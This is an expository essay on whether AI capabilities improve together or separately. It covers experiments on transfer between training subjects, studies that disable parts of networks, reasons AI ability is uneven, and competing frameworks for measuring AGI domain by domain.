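Correlations between scores cannot show what would happen to other abilities if a developer worked on only one. The answer depends on whether one ability drives every score or each ability takes separate work. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, calls the first case a "deep" world and the second a "contingent" one.

AI has produced examples that resemble both narrow and broad improvement. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, could only play Go. A few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

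Suppose a laboratory's new model gains 20 points in both mathematics and vision. One improvement may have raised both scores, or two teams may have raised them separately, and the scores would be the same in either case. If only the mathematics team had worked on the model, vision would still have gained 20 points if the link between the two capacities is deep (one improvement raises both), but nothing if the link is contingent (each capacity needs its own work).

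Researchers use "transfer" to mean improvement on untrained tasks. A simple measure of it is the gain on a test after training on another subject, divided by the gain after training on the test's own subject. This ratio would be 100% in a fully deep world and 0% in a fully contingent one.

### One core or many parts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has long argued that general intelligence has a common core. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adopts his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", or steering events towards a goal in many settings without wasting resources.

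*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from human history that a broad ability to learn can be reused across many tasks. Our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, yet people now dive deeper than sperm whales and fly faster than falcons. Evolution cannot have given us an instinct for building submarines, so people must have drawn on some broader ability. The page also compares two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the shops and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find any address and avoid the traffic.

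Its example from AI is less convincing. A variant of AlphaGo's method broke records at chess and also worked for Atari video games, which shows that one learning method can be used for many games. But the developers trained a separate network for each game, and the network that mastered Go could not play chess.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson said he thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, a huge stock of particular knowledge and tools that many people would have to build up piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into how minds work could make a machine far better at almost everything. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, had described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a crowd of simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI would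 arrive as a collection of services for particular tasks instead of as one general agent.

Both sides were partly wrong. Hanson admired Cyc, whose staff had entered common-sense facts by hand since 1984. Language models have since learned far more common sense from ordinary text, and a single network now does work that once took separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions. But Hanson was right that content matters. Models improved largely because developers gave them more data and computing power, and nobody found a short recipe for thought. If intelligence had a common core, there would also be little reason to expect a model to excel at advanced mathematics but miscount coffee mugs.

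*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* allows for something in between, a general system that builds narrow skills as it needs them. The brain partly fits this description. In people born blind, the area that normally processes vision takes on other tasks, such as reading Braille, so the same tissue can learn different functions. Yet damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and very rarely the reverse happens. If AI models are similar, a developer could use the same method to teach every skill but still have to teach each one separately.

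### What training in one subject does for the others

The experiments start with a language model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers then train it further on one subject in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

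Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same model, Qwen3-14B, in both ways on the same mathematics questions. These are its average scores on four tests of each kind:

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
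| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The last column covers tasks such as following instructions and holding a conversation. Imitation more than halved the model's scores there, while reinforcement learning raised them. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared more than 20 existing models.

Some of the apparent transfer is doubtful. The score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after reinforcement learning and to 68.6% after imitation, even though imitation made the model worse at programming and medical questions. The untrained model may have been failing the planning test for a simple reason, such as the form of its answers. Without that test, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone still raised the average score for other reasoning substantially, from 36.6% to 46.2%.

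Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts and stays closer to what it did before. Its internal activity and choice of words changed less overall. But on the tasks that need little reasoning, the internal change was almost the same size for the two trained models (36.9 and 38.2 on their scale), even though one scored more than twice as high as the other. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) supports the contrast between the methods but not the explanation. Its models scored 83% on school word problems before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning.

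#### Transfer depends on the subject

Some abilities benefit much more than others from training in a different subject. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were a mixture of 36 other types. Gains are in percentage points, and the last column divides the gains from training on other subjects by the gain from training on the same subject.

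| Tested on | Trained on the same subject | Trained on another subject | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 18.2 to 24.2 | 71% to 94% |
| Science | 27.3 | 9.0 to 18.5 | 33% to 68% |
| Puzzles | 26.7 | 2.3 to 3.8 | 9% to 14% |
| Logic | 76.6 | 3.6 to 12.8 | 5% to 17% |

Mathematics behaves as it would in a deep world, while logic behaves almost as it would in a contingent one. Training in logic improved mathematics 94% as much as training in mathematics did, but training in mathematics improved logic only 12% as much as training in logic did. A single ability behind both subjects would not produce this asymmetry.

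The high shares for mathematics and science should be discounted somewhat. The untrained model scored about 40% on the mathematics test, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.6% for the same model on the same test under other conditions. In science, the model started at about 10% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give its answers in the required form, and practice on almost any subject can fix that.

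Yin and colleagues' own experiment largely avoids this problem. They trained the model on 5,000 prompts. Some copies practised mathematics with an automatic check of the final answer. Others practised ordinary chat requests, and a reward model, which is trained to predict what people prefer, scored their replies. The mathematics score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% after mathematics training and to 79.2% after chat training, so chat training produced 93% of the gain from mathematics training. Reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% in both cases, and badly formatted answers were rare throughout.

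The benefit in the other direction, from mathematics training to chat, was smaller. The share of the model's replies that a judge preferred to a rival's rose from 4.3% to 61.2% with chat training and to 29.9% with mathematics training, a gain 45% as large. Checking the final answer rewards correctness but not tone, clarity or helpfulness, so it is not surprising that these improved less.

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models that learned to pick the best of several mathematics answers also got better at picking programs, but learning to pick programs helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, which makes the reward for programming less reliable. Unequal transfer may therefore reflect the quality of the feedback as well as how the abilities are related.

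### Unlocking old abilities or learning new ones

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of two sizes on six subjects. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but they improved much at logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do only after training on those tasks. The explanation the paper offers is that pretraining text contains a great deal of the first group and little of the second. Later training on almost anything may bring out an ability the model already has, but it cannot bring out one the model never learned.

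To see how this works, suppose a model finds the solution to a problem in one attempt out of ten. Its score on a single try is 10%, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9³² = 0.97

If training raises a model's single-attempt success rate from 10% to 60%, its score rises by 50 points, even though the untrained model could nearly always find the solution given enough tries. Researchers can therefore test whether training taught anything new by giving the untrained model many attempts and checking whether it catches up.

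Results are mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or unlocks ones it already has. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the gain comes from unlocking. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead on competition mathematics even with 32 attempts, although the original model might have caught up with more attempts. Cheng and colleagues report that training extended what their models could solve on a type of logic puzzle that rarely appears in pretraining text.

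If unlocking explains most of the transfer to mathematics, the 94% in Yang and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence for a deep world than it appears. In that case, the model learned mathematics from pretraining data that developers had filled with it, rather than from the logic problems.

Training one ability can also make another worse, and the order of training matters. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% in science after training on science alone. Its score fell to 25.4% when they then trained it on mathematics, but reached 40.8% when mathematics came first. These results fit neither a single ability, which should benefit from both subjects in either order, nor unconnected abilities, which should not interfere with each other. The science score probably fell because both subjects use the same parameters, so adjusting them for one can undo what the other needs. Mixing the subjects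 often avoids this damage. The model scored 63.8% in logic when it trained on logic last, after science and mathematics, and 95.4% when it trained on all three together.

### Habits that carry over

Ways of working seem to transfer more easily than specific knowledge. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns with advice from a teacher. Their first answers on programming tasks did not improve, but the models used feedback better and did better over a whole conversation.

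Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, found something similar in a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. They gave it 1,700 programming tasks and rewarded it for the fraction of requested features that worked, but gave it no reward if it broke a feature that had worked before. Meeting 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, while meeting all 12 and breaking one old feature earned 0.

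After training, scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one benchmark, the typical failed attempt before training had passed 86% of the checks, so the model could already do most of the work. Training made it better at covering every requirement, testing its work against the request, and not breaking what already worked.

The largest gain was on very long projects, from one task in 20 to five in 20. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. All six benchmarks involve programming or work at a command line, so they provide little evidence about transfer to other subjects. In a more relevant earlier result from the same group, training on office work, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. Checking one's work and keeping track of instructions help with both office work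 and programming. These habits resemble the executive processes that many different tests require, according to Kovacs and Conway's theory of human intelligence.

### Disabling parts of a network

Two abilities can improve together even if they depend on different mechanisms. Researchers can test whether the mechanisms differ by switching off part of a neural network and seeing which abilities get worse, much as neurologists learn from brain injuries.

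In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from neuroscience to find the units in 18 language models that respond most selectively to language. Switching off those units badly damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for units specialised in reasoning and social understanding, but found them in only some of the models.

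In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the components of language models' weights that they linked to memorised text. The models became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but kept most of their logical reasoning and could still answer questions about a passage they were given. These capacities separated, but not along the usual human categories, because arithmetic declined along with memory for facts. Language models may do arithmetic partly from memory, as children do with multiplication tables.

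Language models have divisions, but these vary from model to model and may not match the capacities that psychologists list. Agüera y Arcas's remark that language models lack the brain's clean divisions is therefore only partly right.

### Why some abilities advance faster

#### Training data

Bhatia built a small language model that shows how training data can produce uneven ability. It plays the 15 puzzle, which involves sliding numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting positions, had a conventional program solve each one, and trained the model to predict the program's moves as if they were words.

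The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles, and in 2,996 of 3,000 cases it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It could not have memorised the puzzles, because there are more than ten trillion possible positions. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It had assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

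Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training puzzles would probably include no such starting position. The training data did include nearly solved boards at the end of every solution, and the model handled them well when it reached them after a long game, but it failed when given the same boards at the start. Unlike a person, the model could solve hard puzzles without being able to solve easy ones.

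Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the fault. Large developers routinely do something similar when they find what their models do badly and train on it. Burnham quotes the writer Steve Newman asking how far developers can get by simply putting an enormous number of things into the training data. If they can get very far, AI could still become good at nearly everything in a contingent world, as long as somebody keeps paying for the data. A toy model trained on only one game cannot show how often large models have such gaps.

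#### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code thousands of times a day, but nobody can check a business strategy until years later.

This problem is worse for harder tasks. In the method Mehta and colleagues used, the model attempts each task eight times and learns from the differences between the attempts. If the reward is pass or fail and all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing. For a task the model solves 5% of the time, the chance of eight failures is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Partial credit helps, so Mehta and colleagues rewarded each requirement separately, but this only works if someone can break the task into checkable parts.

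Yin and colleagues' results for conversation show that reward models loosen this restriction. These models can score work that has no single right answer, but they only predict what people would prefer, so they are less useful when people cannot recognise good work themselves.

#### Developers' priorities

Companies improve what they expect customers to buy. Anthropic's focus on coding probably explains the small "Claudiness" component in benchmark scores. Burnham regards the amount developers spend on training tasks for particular industries as stronger evidence for a contingent world, since they would have less reason to buy these tasks if improvement in one area reliably spread to the rest. This evidence is not conclusive, because training on such tasks might also transfer well to other areas.

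#### Missing machinery for memory

Practice cannot improve an ability if the system lacks a part that the ability needs. Better mathematical reasoning, for example, does not give a language model a lasting memory, because its parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. It does not learn from a month in a job as a new employee would, and has to rely on notes and whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time.

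Performance can improve suddenly when engineers supply a substitute for a missing capacity, as it did when GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3's games with an adapter. But keeping track of the reasoning within one game is much easier than remembering a colleague's preferences for years.

#### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at intelligence tests and draughts, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us even though they involve an enormous amount of computation. He thought we find abstract reasoning hard because it evolved recently and we are not very good at it.

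The paradox helps explain why vision was the models' weakest area in Kelly and colleagues' tests. The availability of data helps explain it too, since people write down their mathematics but not how they keep their balance. But the paradox concerns the order in which abilities develop and does not limit how far they can advance. The best models' vision scores are already rising quickly.

### Uneven results within one job

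OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how unevenly AI agents perform in the company's own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

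That gap of 54 percentage points is much larger than the effect of making tasks longer. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The kind of task therefore appears to predict success better than its length does, although the two kinds of work may also differ in length and difficulty.

The low figure for serving code is surprising, because programming has plentiful data and answers that a computer can check. Perhaps such code can pass its tests and still be too slow or fail under heavy use. "Coding" is too broad a label to predict how well an agent will do. The agents' success at watching training runs was also a very poor guide to their ability to write serving code.

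Between March and October, success rates rose by nearly the same amount for shorter tasks (from 23% to 46%) and longer ones (from 13% to 35%). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Such a change could have a large effect on success rates. Suppose agents did only the two kinds of work above, succeeding at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If researchers raised the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

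*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. Judgement is therefore improving, though it may lag behind the agents' other abilities.

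### Will the unevenness last?

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner gives four reasons to expect AI to remain uneven even as it improves. One is that some kinds of work are hard to check. For example, planning a child's summer around camps, friends and dates doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to define a reward for training AI to do it.

Progress in programming may also fail to carry over to other work because of differences in context. A programmer can give a model the whole of a project's code as text. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages the finances of a university research centre. The colleague has to use several awkward computer systems, work out which instructions are out of date, and know whom to ring for an exception. Even if a developer built a model that could do this job, it might be of little use at another university.

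In some settings, the model also faces opponents, such as customers, hackers or enemy armies, who might try to deceive it. This isn't a concern when it analyzes a scientist's own data. Finally, many jobs that look purely mental depend on physical experience. An event planner benefits from walking around the venue, and a senior chemist giving advice over a video call draws on decades of handling equipment.

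Toner discusses two common replies. The first is that companies will soon have "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person can do from home, so the remaining gaps won't matter. This assumes that the gaps will close, which is the point in dispute. The second is that AI will take over AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. This argument is more serious, because developers have already closed many gaps by working on them, and automated researchers could work on far more at once.

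But researchers, human or machine, need a way to tell whether a weakness has improved. Where good work is hard to recognise, more research effort will help less. OpenAI's results suggest that automated researchers will themselves be uneven, at least at first, and may make the fastest progress on abilities that are already strong.

Toner's examples show how quickly a particular gap can close. In 2024 the best models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. GPT-6.2 Astra's much better vision scores suggest such failures are becoming rarer. Her reasons about missing context and physical experience remain more convincing, because more training on text and pictures does not let a model call a colleague for information or learn by working in a machine shop.

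Both sides could also be right about different things. A system's abilities may remain very uneven even after the weakest of them surpasses human ability, just as a decathlete can beat an amateur at all ten events and still be much better at some than others. Toner accepts that AI may eventually do most or all things better than people. Her claim is about the years before that, when AI is far better than people at some tasks but still needs them to make up for its weaknesses at others.

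## Can general intelligence be measured capacity by capacity?

Anyone who claims that a system is far ahead in one capacity and far behind in another needs a way to measure both. Measuring an ability is harder than scoring a task, because an ability is whatever lets a system do well across a range of tasks. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that a tester who moves from tasks to abilities no longer has a clear definition of which tasks to set. For people, psychologists dealt with this by trying a great many tests over a century and keeping the groupings that recurred. The best-known attempt to measure AI capacity by capacity uses their list of groupings.

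### Ten domains and a percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". They adapt ten domains from the CHC model of human abilities and make each worth 10% of a total, so that 100% means AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models, with these results in percentage points:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
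|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities worth a few points, and a system usually earns the points by passing a threshold. For common sense, it must score more than 85% on a benchmark of everyday physics and more than 80% on one of everyday morality. For science, it needs the top grade on two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American school pupils take for university credit. Inductive reasoning is worth four points, two for pattern puzzles in pictures and two for the same kind of puzzle in words. In each format,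 a system that beats 90% of people gets both points, one that beats at least half gets one, and a weaker one gets none. For long-term memory storage, the tester might show the system a film and ask days later what its main conflict was.

The thresholds discard a lot of information. A model that beats 89% of people at the puzzles scores no higher than one that beats 50%, and a system that scores zero may still have some ability. The standard is also higher than the definition suggests. Since full marks for induction require beating 90% of people, at most about one adult in ten could score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and describe a perfect score as mastery of everything tested, rather than the level of an ordinary graduate.

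Much of the rise from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% came from adding sight and hearing. At least 28 of the 100 points require images or sound: ten for vision, ten for hearing and eight within working memory. GPT-4 earned none of these, and GPT-5 earned 12. The other 18 points came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and knowledge, which added only one point.

The largest gap is in long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. Users compensate by putting whole documents or codebases into the context window, and they give the model a search tool when its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one capacity hides a weakness in another. They doubt that a long context can replace memory in work that depends on weeks of experience.

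Little is known about how newer models would score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, it found that nobody had tested the model directly on several of the proposed dimensions. ARC-AGI results cannot supply the missing scores either. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the grid puzzles to induction, where GPT-5 fell two points short of a perfect score, and the games of ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, where it fell one point short. A model that was perfect at both and matched GPT-5 in everything else would total 60%.

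### How the weights change the total

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight because they did not know which matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning best predicts performance in other domains, but they saw no reason to assume the same of AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Other researchers have started from the same theory and chosen very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the total to sensing and moving, and the other half to the average of four kinds of reasoning. A program without a body would score 50% if it were perfect at all four. Hendrycks and colleagues give physical skill no weight. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of their co-authors.

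The boundaries between domains also affect the total. McGrew lists storage in long-term memory and retrieval from it as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them separately and so give long-term memory twice the weight. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

These are good objections to the total, but they don't apply to the ten separate scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a problem that also affects the profile, because the definition does not say whether doing well when prompted is enough. A system could pass every test and still never start a piece of work unless asked.

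### How the choice of average decides the verdict

Strengths make up for weaknesses much less in a geometric mean than in an arithmetic mean. A system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 81%, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean can make a system look general when it completely lacks an essential capacity. The proposed remedy uses a family of averages,

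M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p sets how far one can compensate for another. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 90% and 40% in two domains, these four give 65%, 60%, 55% and 40%.

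Fourati calculates M(p) for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, although GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% in the version of the scores Fourati used.

The combined score of 24% depends on how one treats a zero. GPT-5's memory score of zero should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% after replacing every zero with one in a million. The tenth root of one in a million is 0.25, so the memory score cuts the mean to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be instead of to zero. With one in a billion, the geometric mean would be about 8%, and with 1% it would be about 39%. The combined score is less sensitive, but with the published profile it would still be about 22% with a true zero and about 36% with a floor of 1%. Since the zero comes from a test with thresholds, nobody knows which floor is right.

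Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 better than 58% does, since two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because scores depend on how hard a test is, and an easier test would have given results closer to 58%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2, but the test doesn't measure long-term memory, such as the ability to recall a film seen the previous weekend.

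Whether strengths should compensate for weaknesses depends on the capacities involved. A blind professor would score zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean would put her general intelligence at zero, which is absurd. A professor who could not form new memories would need constant help, even if she were brilliant in conversation. No single value of p can treat both cases correctly.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

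Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Ryan Burnell, who had earlier led the study that found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, developed this framework at Google DeepMind. It draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as test scores, and it starts with eight basic faculties:

- perception;
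- generation, which means producing speech, text or movement;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowing about and controlling one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response.

Two of the faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The researchers hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they would record it on every test.

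The researchers propose testing in three stages. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and an independent body should check them. Next, a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

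Comparing machines with people who took the same test improves on thresholds that researchers choose by judgement. But the resulting profile is easy to misread. A system above the human median on all ten faculties would be unusual by human standards, though it sounds like an average person. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. If the faculties were uncorrelated, it would be one in 1,024.

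The framework was published without results for any real system because many of the tests it needed did not exist. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties with the largest gaps in available tests.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what to test. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge only what it achieves. A model that reliably looks up its own notes from last month would then count as having a working long-term memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think such a tool may only hide the lack of one. Burnell and colleagues admit that, by their approach, a person would seem to become more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system is better for predicting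 what a product will do, since customers get the tools along with the model, but finding out what the model itself has learned requires testing it without tools.

Both lists come from the study of people. Burnell and colleagues think that some human faculties are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines probably have some faculties that people lack. A profile built from either list would miss those machine-only faculties.

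### Turning jaggedness into a number

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind group that includes Burnell, proposes a way to measure how uneven a profile is. Each score is expressed as its distance from the human average, in human standard deviations. The distance is capped, for example at three in either direction, so that one extreme result does not dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these distances. A model that scores two standard deviations below the human average on everything has an index of zero, as does one that scores two above.

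Their worked example uses only two tests, a mathematics competition and ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning. With two tests, the index is half the gap between the scores, which gives 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both tests, at 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above average, and its lower index of 0.91 means its abilities were also more even.

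The indices depend heavily on the comparison group. The mathematics competition attracts pupils who are good at the subject, whereas ordinary members of the public took the visual test. Measured against ordinary adults, both models would probably hit the cap of three in mathematics, which would make their indices 2.01 and 1.27. The cap also means that once a model is more than three standard deviations above people at everything, its index is zero, even if it is vastly better at some things than others. That suits a measure meant to warn users about unexpected failures, but we cannot use the index to tell whether a superhuman system's capacities are still advancing at different rates.

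Morris and colleagues acknowledge that human cognitive categories may be a poor guide to practical usefulness, and suggest using practical skills or the tasks people actually give to AI instead. But lists of practical skills are very long. One European catalogue contains about 14,000 skills.

### Rating the tasks

Another approach starts from what each task requires. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used task difficulty to separate a system's generality from its capability, much as Dhar and colleagues later did. Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty, with equally many tasks at each. A system that solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it is as capable as one that solves half the tasks at every level, but it is more general. A system that solves everything up to level 2 and nothing above it is general but has low capability. This kind of generality is a property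 of a single system and can be measured without comparing it to a population, unlike the shared variance on which Gignac and Szodorai base their description of AGI.

ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, replaces the single order of difficulty with 18 scales. These cover demands such as attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for rating any question on each scale. A model's results on rated questions show how quickly its success rate falls as each demand grows.

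A model might handle difficult reasoning but have little knowledge of chemistry. In a chemistry exam, one question might need a long argument from familiar facts, and another a single obscure fact. The model's overall exam score would imply the same chance of success on both, but its ADeLe profile would predict success on the first and failure on the second.

The ADeLe Team tested such predictions on 15 language models. It scored them by how often a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The average score was 0.82 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 on tasks not used to fit the predictions. Some of what the method learned therefore carries over to new tasks, though its predictions for individual questions remained far from certain. The team first released these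 results in March 2025, so they provide little evidence about today's agents.

The same ratings show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the capacities its makers claimed it measured with those it did measure. Of all the capacities in either group, the share in both was highest, at 40%, for a set of university science problems. It was zero for nine benchmarks, including one named "Reasoning".

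The team prefers this method to factor analysis because factor analysis can find a capacity only if models differ in it. For example, it would miss long-term memory storage in any sample of models that all scored zero on it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did.

ADeLe also offers the best answer to the complaint that every list of capacities is arbitrary. The team says the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers check which ones predict success and drop those that don't. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues' total nor Google DeepMind's framework has yet passed such a test. Predicting success can justify a list, but it doesn't show that the entries are separate mechanisms. If two scales nearly always rise together across tasks, a list with one of them may predict success as well as a list with both.

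### People and models on four scales

Human landmarks are useful only if people and models can be measured in the same way, and a single scale cannot do this. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate science questions, whereas many models have shown the opposite pattern. A September 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore uses four axes. It gives each test-taker scores for four abilities, and each benchmark four weights for how much it draws on each ability. The calculation includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models.

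| Axis | Tests that define it | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Above average people, level with skilled generalists | Reach experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, advanced mathematics | Above every human group | Already passed |
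| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as freelance projects and software engineering | About level with skilled generalists | Pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and general knowledge | Unknown, as no recent model has taken them | None |

Four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one did. This is further evidence that a single number omits information, and the difference between people and models makes the omission especially large here.

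The details are much less secure. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six for each test-taker. With so few scores, repeated runs of the calculation settled on different sets of axes, so the researchers added two assumptions. They required the calculation to rate experts at least as high as generalists on every axis, and committees at least as high as their members. They also nudged it toward rating each new model in a family above the one before. The runs then agreed about the axes, but four of the ten still placed the human groups differently. In those four, models were about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks but were still below average people in fluid intelligence.

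Another weakness of the spring 2027 projection for fluid intelligence is that no experts in the data had taken any of the three tests that define that axis. The expert level that models are projected to pass is therefore unmeasured, and comes largely from the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists.

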